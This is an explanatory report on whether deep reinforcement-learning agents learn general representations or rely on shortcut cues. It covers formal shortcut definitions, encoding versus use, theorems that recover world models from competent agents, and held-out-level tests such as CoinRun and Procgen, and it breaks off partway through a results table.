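# Do deep reinforcement-learning agents learn general representations or exploit narrow features, and how can we tell?

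## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games and board games, to control robots and, more recently, to search the web or write code using language models. A network can earn a high reward either because it has learned how its task works or because it relies on something that merely accompanied reward during training. These two cases look the same as long as conditions stay as they were in training, and telling them apart takes several different kinds of evidence.

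### How reward trains an agent

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as one frame of a game, and takes an action, such as a joystick move. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward, which is often zero. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and here it is a neural network. Most tasks are divided into episodes, such as one game from start to finish.

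Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for about 0.86, so a policy that gets there sooner earns more. The return to expect from a situation under a given policy is the value of that situation. Many agents include a network that predicts it, and the prediction is the value estimate.

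Two training algorithms come up often. DQN (deep Q-network) learns action values, which are predictions of the return that would follow each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts the policy directly in small, clipped steps, making actions more probable if they turned out better than the value estimate predicted. DQN trains on stored experience from many earlier versions of the policy, whereas PPO trains on fresh experience from the current version.

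Training adjusts the network's weights to make predictions of return more accurate or rewarded actions more probable. The network can come to rely on any regularity in the observations that helps with this, because neither procedure refers to a ball, a maze or a goal.

### What a training score leaves open

The 2015 paper that introduced DQN and tested it on Atari video games says that agents must "derive efficient representations of the environment" from raw sensory input and "use these to generalize past experience to new situations" (quoted in Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). The sentence describes the problem an agent faces. But the paper presented DQN as an agent that copes with this problem, and Delfosse and colleagues treat the sentence as a claim about what such agents do.

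They complain that researchers have rarely tested the second half of it. Researchers usually train and evaluate an agent in the same environment, which hides any reliance on accidental regularities, such as the Pong agent's use of the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height. An Atari score does reflect some generalisation, since the agent will meet screens that differ in detail from all earlier ones. But in Pong, the opponent's paddle and the ball still move together on those new screens.

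### A formal definition of a shortcut

Call u the task variable, a fact about the environment that the right action depends on, such as the position of the ball. Call v a cue that accompanies u but is not what makes the action right. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, define a policy free of the shortcut as one for which

P(a|u,v) = P(a|u)

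where a is the action. For someone who already knows u, learning v adds nothing to a forecast of what the agent will do. A policy takes a shortcut when this equation fails. Tong and colleagues measure how badly it fails by the conditional mutual information I(a;v|u), the number of bits that v adds about the action once u is known. They take the u and v notation from Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, who also give the precondition for trouble: u and v are not statistically independent in the training data. Both groups trained robots on recorded demonstrations, not by reward. The definition carries over anyway, because it refers only to what the finished policy does.

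An invented example shows why reward cannot guarantee that the equation holds. An agent walks down a corridor to a fork. Food lies on the left or the right (u), and reaching it earns a reward of 1. A lamp glows on one side (v), and in all 1,000 training episodes it glows on the side with the food.

| Food (u) | Lamp (v) | Training episodes | Reward if the policy follows the food | Reward if the policy follows the lamp |
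|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| left | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two policies take the same action in every training episode, so these rewards give a learning algorithm no basis for preferring one. The mutual information I(a;v|u) is also zero for both, because v never varies in training when u is fixed. The policies differ only on the combinations in the two empty rows. If each policy is run for 250 episodes of every combination, the food policy earns 1,000 and the lamp policy earns 500, and I(a;v|u) is 0 bits for the food policy and 1 bit for the lamp policy.

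Xing and colleagues found this pattern in a real robot. They fine-tuned a policy on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and a different instruction filmed from viewpoint B. The robot then carried out the first instruction when it was given the second from viewpoint A. A policy may also fail on such a crossed pairing simply because the scene is unfamiliar. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), also on robots, therefore reports a separate shortcut rate, which is the share of crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training.

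A shortcut can form even if the cue and the task variable sometimes disagree. If lamp and food disagreed in 50 of the 1,000 training episodes, the lamp policy would earn 950 and the food policy 1,000. Reward would favour the food only slightly, and a second condition listed by Tong and colleagues could favour the lamp, because the cue may be easier for the network to extract than the task variable. In some tasks, using a shortcut barely changes the reward. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models that ran web searches on mathematics problems because of an irrelevant tag in the prompt. Checking only the final answer can miss this habit, since the answer may still be correct.

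The coincidence can come from the agent's own routine as well as from the environment's designer. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed this in *Bad Habits* and called it policy confounding. In their Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal appears only at the start, and the agent must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The right goal earns +1, the wrong one −1, and each step costs 0.1. The agent has access to its past observations, so it could rely on the signal throughout. But once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can infer the signal from its location alone. If we then find the agent at the green goal, we can predict a reward of +1, but if we place it there by hand, the reward will be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

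Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. The PPO agents' return on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as they trained further and settled into their two routes. DQN agents that stored 100,000 past experiences kept choosing correctly, but those that stored 10,000 got worse. Replacing 20 per cent of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline. These are very small grid worlds, and the paper does not establish how common the effect is in realistic settings. But the agents lost a behaviour they had partly acquired, although the designers had put no misleading cue in the environment, and the loss did not show in the training return.

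### Encoded and used

Apart from how an agent behaves, we can ask whether its network's activity carries any information about the task variable. People often confuse this with the question of whether the policy uses that information, so they treat "the network represents the ball" as if it meant "the network uses the ball to choose its actions".

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on recognising the intentions of drones, gives definitions that distinguish them. It says a representation encodes a variable if the mutual information between the two exceeds a positive threshold. This condition is weak, because the raw pixels of Pong meet it for the ball's position before any learning has happened. A stronger condition is that a specified kind of readout, such as a linear classifier, recovers the variable from the network's activity with a specified accuracy. This report uses "encoded"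 in the stronger sense from here on. Whether a variable is encoded then depends on the readout, because a nonlinear classifier may recover a variable that a linear one cannot.

A policy uses a variable if changing the variable, or the internal activity that carries it, changes the action while everything else is held fixed. A variable can be read out from a network's activity without being used. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* proves this by constructing a classifier whose activity reveals one variable while its output depends only on another. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports the same effect in networks trained on language tasks. In its controlled tests, a readout recovered a property with high accuracy although the task did not need it.

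A network can use only information that its activity contains, so, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) puts it, extractability is a necessary condition for use but not a sufficient one. However, a particular classifier can miss information that is there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activity at the objects' positions changed the network's answer, though classifiers recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, classifiers recovered the count from the same positions with high accuracy, but swapping the activity had no effect.

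*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) gives the cleanest measurements of both for agents trained by reward. Each task is a hidden machine with a handful of states. Symbols arrive one at a time, about half chosen by the agent and the rest by chance, and each symbol moves the machine to its next state. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and it receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the simplest task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Because the machine is known, Allchin can compute the best achievable return and check the network's activity against the true state at every step.

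The agents fell far short of the best return on two of the tasks, apparently for different reasons. On the barcode checksum task, a linear readout of the state beat always guessing the most common state by 3 percentage points, although a network of the same type learned the state perfectly when trained on it directly. On the task that required sequences ending in 1000, the readout beat guessing by 62 points, but the agents still collected only 41 per cent of the best return. Reward alone could not have distinguished these cases. The agents rarely earned high reward without encoding the state adequately, reaching 85 per cent of the best return on only two of the 106 randomly generated machines where their encoding was inadequate.

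Allchin also tested whether agents used the state, on a task about sequences ending in 101, by editing the activity along the direction that carried it. Across five training runs that differed only in their seed, the random starting point, the action changed as predicted in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for a random edit of the same size. The targeted edit did better than the random one in three of the five runs. Whether the agent used the state therefore varied between agents that shared a task, an architecture and a training algorithm.

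### Four possible findings

For any one task variable, then, an investigation can come out in four ways. With the food and the lamp they look like this:

1. Not encoded: no reasonable readout recovers the side of the food from the network's activity, and the agent goes by the lamp.
2. Encoded but unused: a readout recovers the side of the food, but altering that activity leaves the agent's turn unchanged.
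3. Encoded and used but overridden in some situations: the agent turns towards the food when the lamp is off or dim, and towards the lamp when it is bright.
4. Encoded and used throughout: the agent turns towards the food whatever the lamp does, and altering the activity that carries the food's side alters the turn.

Only "encoded and used throughout" counts as a general representation of the variable, and "throughout" can only mean in every situation tested so far. A single test is rarely enough to tell which finding applies. If the lamp is bright and on the wrong side, an agent whose network encodes nothing about the food makes the same wrong turn as an agent that normally goes by the food but follows the lamp here.

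The question of whether an agent has general representations has no single answer until we specify a variable, because the findings for one agent can differ from variable to variable. A PPO agent in the Frozen T-Maze has to use its location to get down the corridor, but it has stopped using the signal. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues similarly, on philosophical grounds, that a system understands particular properties of its target, to a greater or lesser degree, and often in fragments that do not add up to a unified understanding.

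Some kinds of evidence concern what an agent encodes, and others concern what it uses. Theorems about agents that succeed across many tasks concern encoding, since they derive what information must be recoverable from any such agent. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a frozen network's activity, also concern only encoding. The remaining methods concern use. Scores on held-out levels, which come from the same generator as the training levels but were not used in training, show whether whatever the policy relies on still works there, but they don't identify it. Altering one element of a familiar game can single out a particular cue. Training with two cues that always coincide and then separating them shows which of the two the policy uses. Opponents trained to beat an agent test the limits of use, because they look for situations where a usually competent agent fails. Saliency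 maps, which mark influential parts of the input, are only weak evidence of use. Activation interventions are the most direct test of use, because they change the internal activity itself and check whether the action changes as predicted.

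## What theory says an agent must have learned if it succeeds widely

DQN and PPO are model-free algorithms, so they do not explicitly train any part of the agent to predict what an action will lead to. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such an agent could become widely capable without learning to predict this anyway. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation, because the world can serve as its own model. The good regulator theorem of 1970, which people on the other side often cite, does not prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem's "model" is only a fixed rule for choosing actions, and that a rule that picks the same action in every situation would qualify.

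Since 2024, several theorems have derived what an agent must have learned from an assumption about how well it does across many goals or environments. Usually this is a world model, which is information about what each action leads to or how the parts of the environment affect one another. The theorems measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy.

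### Coping with changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe an environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. The agent makes one decision, and its utility (a score, like a reward) depends on the decision and on some of the variables. An intervention changes variables from outside, for instance by fixing one at a certain value or adding noise to it. The agent's regret after an intervention is

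δ = (expected utility of the best policy) − (expected utility of the agent's policy)

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret after every intervention in a large class, its policies determine the whole causal network upstream of the utility, including the arrows and the probabilities. If its regret is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate network, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. This network may omit weak causal links.

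The proof relies on finding the point at which an agent's decision flips. In an invented example, an agent predicts whether a road is icy and earns 1 for a correct prediction. The true chance of ice is 0.8, and we want to recover the chance the agent uses. We tell the agent that with probability q someone has cleared the ice, and that otherwise nothing has changed, so the chance of ice becomes 0.8 × (1 − q). As we raise q, a zero-regret agent switches from "icy" to "clear" when this chance falls below one half, at q = 0.375. We can calculate the original probability from that switching point, as 1 / (2 × (1 − 0.375)) = 0.8. We then repeat the test, but also tell the agent that the air is held at −10 °C. If the switch moves to q = 0.44, the chance of ice has risen to about 0.9, so temperature affects ice.

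This theorem applies only to an agent that does well after interventions on every variable in the environment and receives a description of each intervention as an input. Richens and Everitt argue that the second condition makes their result stronger, because an agent that had to detect the change would need at least as much knowledge. One objection in *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is that real agents learn of changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which rules out most reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version without that restriction.

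Richens and Everitt also explain why training data may not be enough to produce such an agent. Even unlimited data on how often cold and ice occur together will not generally show which causes the other. An agent can't adapt to every intervention if its training data don't determine the causal structure, however well it fits those data.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the full state and does not randomise its actions. It takes a goal as input, so the same agent can pursue different goals.

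A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a composite goal offers a choice of sequences, any of which will do. The depth N of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth N,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

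Here δ is a proportion, whereas Richens and Everitt defined it as a difference. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 48 per cent of the time.

Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) )

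The estimate improves as the agent fails less or handles deeper goals. Depth can make up for a high failure rate, because for any fixed failure rate δ below 1, the error bound shrinks towards zero as the goal depth N grows. But when the probability p is small, the error can be large relative to p, so an agent may do well enough without knowing much about rare outcomes.

A second theorem shows that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step, its policy places no limit on any of these probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. For example, if one button opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with 0.8, the agent presses the first, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. The theorem shows that these agents can be optimal without a world model, not that they lack one.

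### Recovering a probability from choices

The proof of the main theorem is a procedure that anyone with access to the agent could carry out. For example, suppose a sticky drawer opens with probability 0.35 each time a robot pulls it, and we want to recover this number from the robot's choices.

1. Choose a number of tries, n, and a second action besides pulling, such as waiting. We will use n = 20.
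2. Give the robot an either-or goal for some number k. It can pull as its very first action, and then the drawer must open at most k times in 20 tries. Or it can wait as its first action, and then the drawer must open more than k times in 20 tries. The robot starts away from the drawer, so its first action only signals which option it has taken.
3. Record the first action and stop. The robot does not have to carry out the rest.
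4. Raise k from 0 until the first action changes from waiting to pulling. Call the value at which this happens k*.
5. Take k*/n as the estimate of the probability.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the full world model. The method works because only the first action involves a real choice. Every pull of the closed drawer counts as a try, and the robot can't change the chance that a pull succeeds. With no deadline, a competent robot can always get back to the closed drawer for the next try. The number of openings therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin, and the robot has to judge which side of k it will probably fall on.

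| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Choice if δ = 0 | Choice if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.882 | more than k | more than k |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | more than k | more than k |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | more than k | either |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | at most k | either |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | at most k | at most k |

An optimal robot switches at k* = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20 = 0.35. The estimate is exact only because 0.35 is a multiple of 1/20. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the less likely option as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40.

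In the theorem's terms, a goal of 20 tries has depth 41, with one step for the first action and two for each try (reaching the drawer to pull it and getting the required result). With N = 41 and δ = 0.5, the error bound is 0.15, and the actual errors are at most 0.05. The paper uses k*/n for this general bound, but its published algorithm returns (k* − ½)/n, which would be 0.325 for the optimal robot.

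These goals are strange to ask of an agent, because 20 tries have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible orders of success and failure, and each either-or goal divides all of them between its two options. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, we can ask an optimal robot to choose between one opening in one try and s failures in a row. If it prefers two failures to one opening, then p ≤ (1 − p)², so p is at most 0.382. If it also prefers one opening to three failures, then p ≥ (1 − p)³, so p is between 0.318 and 0.382.

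Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as their failure rate is below one half. An agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin at every k, and its choices would be uninformative. A further extension covers agents that cannot see the full state, but Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve the test goals by making the right first choice and then moving at random, even in an environment where every state looks the same. So although the goals are long, they test little more than whether the agent can judge one probability.

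Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error for goals of depth 50 fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the recovered models were fairly accurate on average. However, these agents had an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but not that model-free training produces one.

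### Recovering a model from action values

An agent like DQN does not take goals as input, but it does have action values. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) asked when these values determine where each action leads.

Values for one goal may not be enough to work out where an action leads. In a maze with a single rewarded exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit. With a discount factor of 0.9, every square three steps away has the value 0.9³ = 0.729. If an action leads to one of two such squares, we cannot tell which from the action's value. Values for a second goal can distinguish the squares. If the first square is one step from that goal and the second is five, their values are 0.9 and 0.59.

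The problem is harder when an action's outcome is random. In the Bellman equation, which DQN's training uses, an action's value is the average worth of the states it may lead to, where a state's worth is the reward on arrival plus the discounted value of what follows. For example, if landing in A, B or C is worth 1, 0.5 and 0 for some goal, an action with a value of 0.5 could lead to B for certain, or to A and C with equal probability. A second goal, for which B is worth 1 and the others 0, can distinguish these cases. If the action's value for that goal is 0, it never leads to B, so it must lead to A and C equally often.

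Each goal gives one equation for the unknown probabilities. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment where actions have random outcomes, having as many goals as states is enough to determine these probabilities for almost any reward function. If each action has only one possible outcome, a single goal is enough for almost any reward function, because the next state is the only one whose worth matches the action's value. The maze is an exception because its all-or-nothing reward gives many squares the same value. These results require accurate values for every action in every state, including states the agent rarely or never visited in training.

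Letcher and colleagues introduced P-learning to extract the model in practice. Ordinary Q-learning, the method behind DQN, adjusts the values until they fit the environment. P-learning holds the agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the environment until the two satisfy the Bellman equation. They applied it to agents trained on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, with only four target positions for the fingertip. The recovered model was very accurate, even though the agents' values were not. New policies trained entirely inside this model achieved near-optimal returns on goals the agents had never pursued, such as reaching a certain joint velocity.

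They then varied the width and depth of the agent's network, with ten seeds for each size. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its recovered model was −0.98, so the sizes that earned more almost always had the more accurate model. This result comes from one task, and network size may have improved the return and the accuracy of the model separately. None of the agents had a misleading cue to rely on, so the correlation doesn't show that a high return would still imply an accurate model if such a cue were present.

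Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. One agent was trained on target positions and the other on target velocities. The models that P-learning recovered from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But it also means that the two models share most of their errors, and some of these may come from P-learning itself.

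### When the agent is not told which environment it is in

All of these results give the agent its goal or its circumstances as an input, or read off its values separately for each goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that knows its goal but has to work out from experience which of several environments it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory when it reaches that state must differ between them, because the observation and the goal are the same and only memory can change the action.

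More exactly, the memories must differ if the agent's regret in each environment is below

½ · ρ · γᵀ · g

where ρ is the least probability with which a near-optimal policy reaches the shared state, T is the latest step at which it does so, γ is the discount factor, and g is the least that a wrong action costs there. The condition is easiest to meet when the state is hard to avoid, comes early and punishes mistakes heavily.

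Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with one arm going up and the other down. In one version, the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent is normally not told which version it is in. A DQN agent without memory reached the correct end in 19 per cent of episodes, which is worse than guessing, because it often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded in 75 to 88 per cent, and a DQN agent that was told the version always succeeded. A linear classifier trained on the agents' internal activity could not distinguish the versions when the agents first arrived at the fork. After they had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97 per cent of the time for agents with memory, but was still at chance for the agent without it.

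ForkWorld does not strictly test the theorem. The theorem defines regret relative to a policy that suits the actual version from the start, but the corridor gives no clue about the controls. An agent that isn't told the version must therefore choose the wrong arm at least half the time in one of the two versions, which makes its regret too high for the theorem to apply. The experiment does show the mechanism, though, because the agents came to hold the hidden fact in memory once they had evidence of it.

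Unlike the others, this theorem concerns the agent's internal state as well as its choices. But it requires very little of that state. In ForkWorld, a single bit recording whether the controls are swapped would be enough. To show that memory yields a model of what each action leads to, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough to predict values for a family of extra goals that test one-step outcomes.

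### What follows for an agent that does well in training

The theorems don't imply that an agent that plays well must have a world model, or that an agent with a world model must have general representations.

The second step is mistaken because a model recovered from an agent's choices need not be one that the network uses. The procedure for the sticky drawer finds k* from a series of answers, and the network can produce each answer without containing the number 0.35 anywhere. A huge lookup table listing the right first action for every goal would pass the same test. The Alignment Forum post makes this objection to the 2024 theorem and compares the theorem with a well-known result about betting. If a person's bets are consistent enough, we can work out a scale of preferences from them, but the person may not consult such a scale. Richens and colleagues accept this limit on their own theorem.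 They say it establishes that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it.

They add that the network's activations must also contain the information, since the policy is computed from them. This is true only in the weak sense that the pixels of Pong contain the ball's position. Still, a network is unlikely to learn a lookup table for millions of goals, and a compact network may have to compute its answers from something like a model. Finding out whether it does requires examining the network's internals, as researchers did when they found planning inside an agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

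The first step fails because the theorems assume wide competence, which high reward in training does not establish. In the corridor with the food and the lamp, the agent that follows the lamp has zero regret in training. Once we move the lamp to the other side, the agent has the maximum possible regret, and the 2024 theorem implies nothing about what it has learned. The 2025 theorem would not help either, even if the agent achieved every possible goal in the original corridor. The lamp and the food are always together there, so no goal in that environment depends on which of them matters. Richens and colleagues make the same point more generally, that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

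We could use the theorems in reverse. If the model recovered from an agent is wrong by more than the bound allows, the agent is less competent than we assumed. But the 2025 procedure needs an agent that accepts arbitrary goals, so it doesn't work on a PPO agent trained only to win at Pong, which doesn't take goals as input.

The theorems are more useful when applied to one part of the environment at a time. The proof for the drawer relies only on the robot's competence at the drawer goals, so a robot that handles those well must have the drawer's probability roughly right, whatever it does elsewhere in the room. We can't infer from its success with the drawer how it would handle the window. Similarly, a training score supports conclusions only about distinctions that affected the reward in training.

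## Testing on levels the agent has never seen

To get more information than a training score provides, researchers usually test the agent on levels it did not train on. This requires a game with a level generator, a program that builds a different level from each number it receives. Researchers train the agent on levels built from N of these numbers, then freeze the network and test it on held-out levels built from other numbers.

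The generalisation gap is the training score minus the held-out score. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

gap = (1/N) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) − E[R]

where R_i is the agent's expected return on training level i and E[R] is its expected return on a random level from the generator. The held-out levels provide an estimate of E[R].

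### Memorised levels

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small mazes. The best agents reached the maximum training reward whether they had trained on 10 mazes or 10,000. Their rewards on new mazes varied widely, and those trained on only 10 did badly.

To test how much an agent could memorise, Zhang and colleagues randomly chose objects in each training maze and switched them from good to bad or from bad to good. The switches stayed the same whenever the agent returned to that maze. In the most extreme version, an object's appearance gave no information about its reward, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum reward. Neither varying the starting position nor randomly repeating the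 agent's previous action reliably prevented or exposed memorisation in these mazes, though Atari researchers had hoped these methods would deal with it.

CoinRun, a platform game from Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, made the gap easy to measure. The agent starts at the far left of each level and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The same paper includes RandomMazes, in which the agent sees only the part of the maze around it. These are the percentages of levels the agents solved:

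| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, held-out | RandomMazes, training | RandomMazes, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |

When an agent trains on 100 CoinRun levels, the gap between its scores on training and held-out levels is about 33 points. The gap almost vanishes with 16,000 training levels, but on RandomMazes that takes roughly 128,000. A small gap doesn't guarantee a high score. A smaller network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels also had a gap of under 2 points, but it solved only 88 per cent of the held-out levels.

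In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to 16 games, including CoinRun, in a benchmark called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Repeating the experiment with every size of training set would take too much computing for routine use, so they recommended a fixed 500 levels in the hard setting, which is about where agents begin to generalise, or 200 in the easy one.

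"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" describes agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one led to the next and failing ended the episode. This resembles how researchers train agents on Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when they were tested on levels in random order, almost nothing they had learned carried over.

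### Overfitting to what is on the screen

An agent can also do badly on new levels because it relies on parts of the image that have nothing to do with how the game works. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. Their example is *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where an agent trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving right. If a level always unfolds in the same way, the agent can use the timer on the scoreboard to judge how far it has got and therefore when to jump. On a new level, the same timer reading corresponds to a different place.

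Agents that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The gains were modest, so the scoreboard was probably not the agents' only problem. The agents also seemed to respond to clouds and other background objects, which move as the character advances.

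Song and colleagues describe each observation as a combination of two parts, f(s) and g_θ(s). Both depend on the state s of the game, but f is the same in every level, while g changes with the level θ. An invented example shows how a network comes to rely on g. Suppose the right action is a number x, and the agent computes its action as

a · f + b · g

with weights a and b that both start at zero. In every level f = x. In level 1, g = x as well, but in level 2, g = −x. If we train on level 1 alone, any weights that add up to 1 give the right action. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, treats the two inputs identically and ends at a = b = ½. The agent is then perfect on level 1, but in level 2 the two halves cancel and its action is always 0. Training on both levels leaves only one solution, a = 1 and b = 0.

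Song and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear control problem, where gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on g. The example also shows that more training levels help because each new level rules out some of the policies that fitted the earlier ones.

### Uncertainty about a new level

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a gap between training and test performance can have a cause besides the agent learning the wrong thing. A finite set of training levels leaves the agent uncertain about how new levels work, so it effectively can't see the full state, even if the screen shows everything. The best way to act under this uncertainty may be something that was never worth doing in training.

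We can turn one of their proofs into a small game with the same rewards. Each level shows a symbol that determines whether the left or right button is correct. The agent gets one action. Pressing the correct button earns 1 point, pressing the wrong one loses 2, and waiting earns 0. The agent has learned every symbol in the training levels, but now it sees a new one that is equally likely to mean left or right.

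| Action | If left is correct | If right is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Press right | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best policy here, although it is not the best policy for any single level. If left is correct with probability p, given what the agent has seen, pressing left earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, so the agent should press it only if p is above two thirds. Training doesn't teach the agent this, because it has learned the correct button for every training symbol, and pressing that button always earns more than waiting.

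An agent that gets several tries should also learn from its mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess carried a penalty of 1, and the agent kept guessing at the same picture until it was right or had made 20 guesses. On new pictures, it either got the answer immediately or repeated the same wrong answer to the end. Suppose one label has an 80 per cent chance of being right and another has a 20 per cent chance. Always giving the likelier label leads to 4 wrong guesses on average, because a fifth of the episodes contain 20 wrong guesses. An agent that remembers its guesses can switch after the first failure, which reduces the average to 0.2. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the two labels' chances of being right. It then picks the likelier label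 two thirds of the time and makes about 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

Ghosh and colleagues turned the argument into a training method called LEEP. It trains four PPO agents on overlapping samples of the levels, discourages them from disagreeing, and combines them into a policy that can still take any action at least one of them favours. LEEP beat ordinary PPO on held-out levels in three of the four Procgen games they tried. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's held-out score fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, a drop that LEEP avoided.

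An agent may represent the walls and exit of a new maze correctly and still score worse there than in training because it never learned what to do when it gets stuck. An agent can also improve its score on new levels just by searching better. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) introduced ExpGen, a method that trains a group of agents and takes the action they choose when they agree. When they disagree, it explores until it reaches a place where they may agree again. After training on 200 levels, it solved 83 per cent of new levels in Procgen's Maze and 74 per cent in Heist, where the agent has to collect keys and open locks. Some of that success comes from searching, so not all of it is evidence that the agents represent mazes in a general way.

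### Where the gap stands now

Researchers still use the 200-level test, for instance in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, give recent results for ten of the games. They compared a standard PPO network with one that learns to ignore most of the connections between different parts of the image. Five of the games show the range of average returns:

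| Game | Standard, training | Standard, held-out | Sparse, training | Sparse, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.78 | 8.92 | 9.51 | 8.84 |
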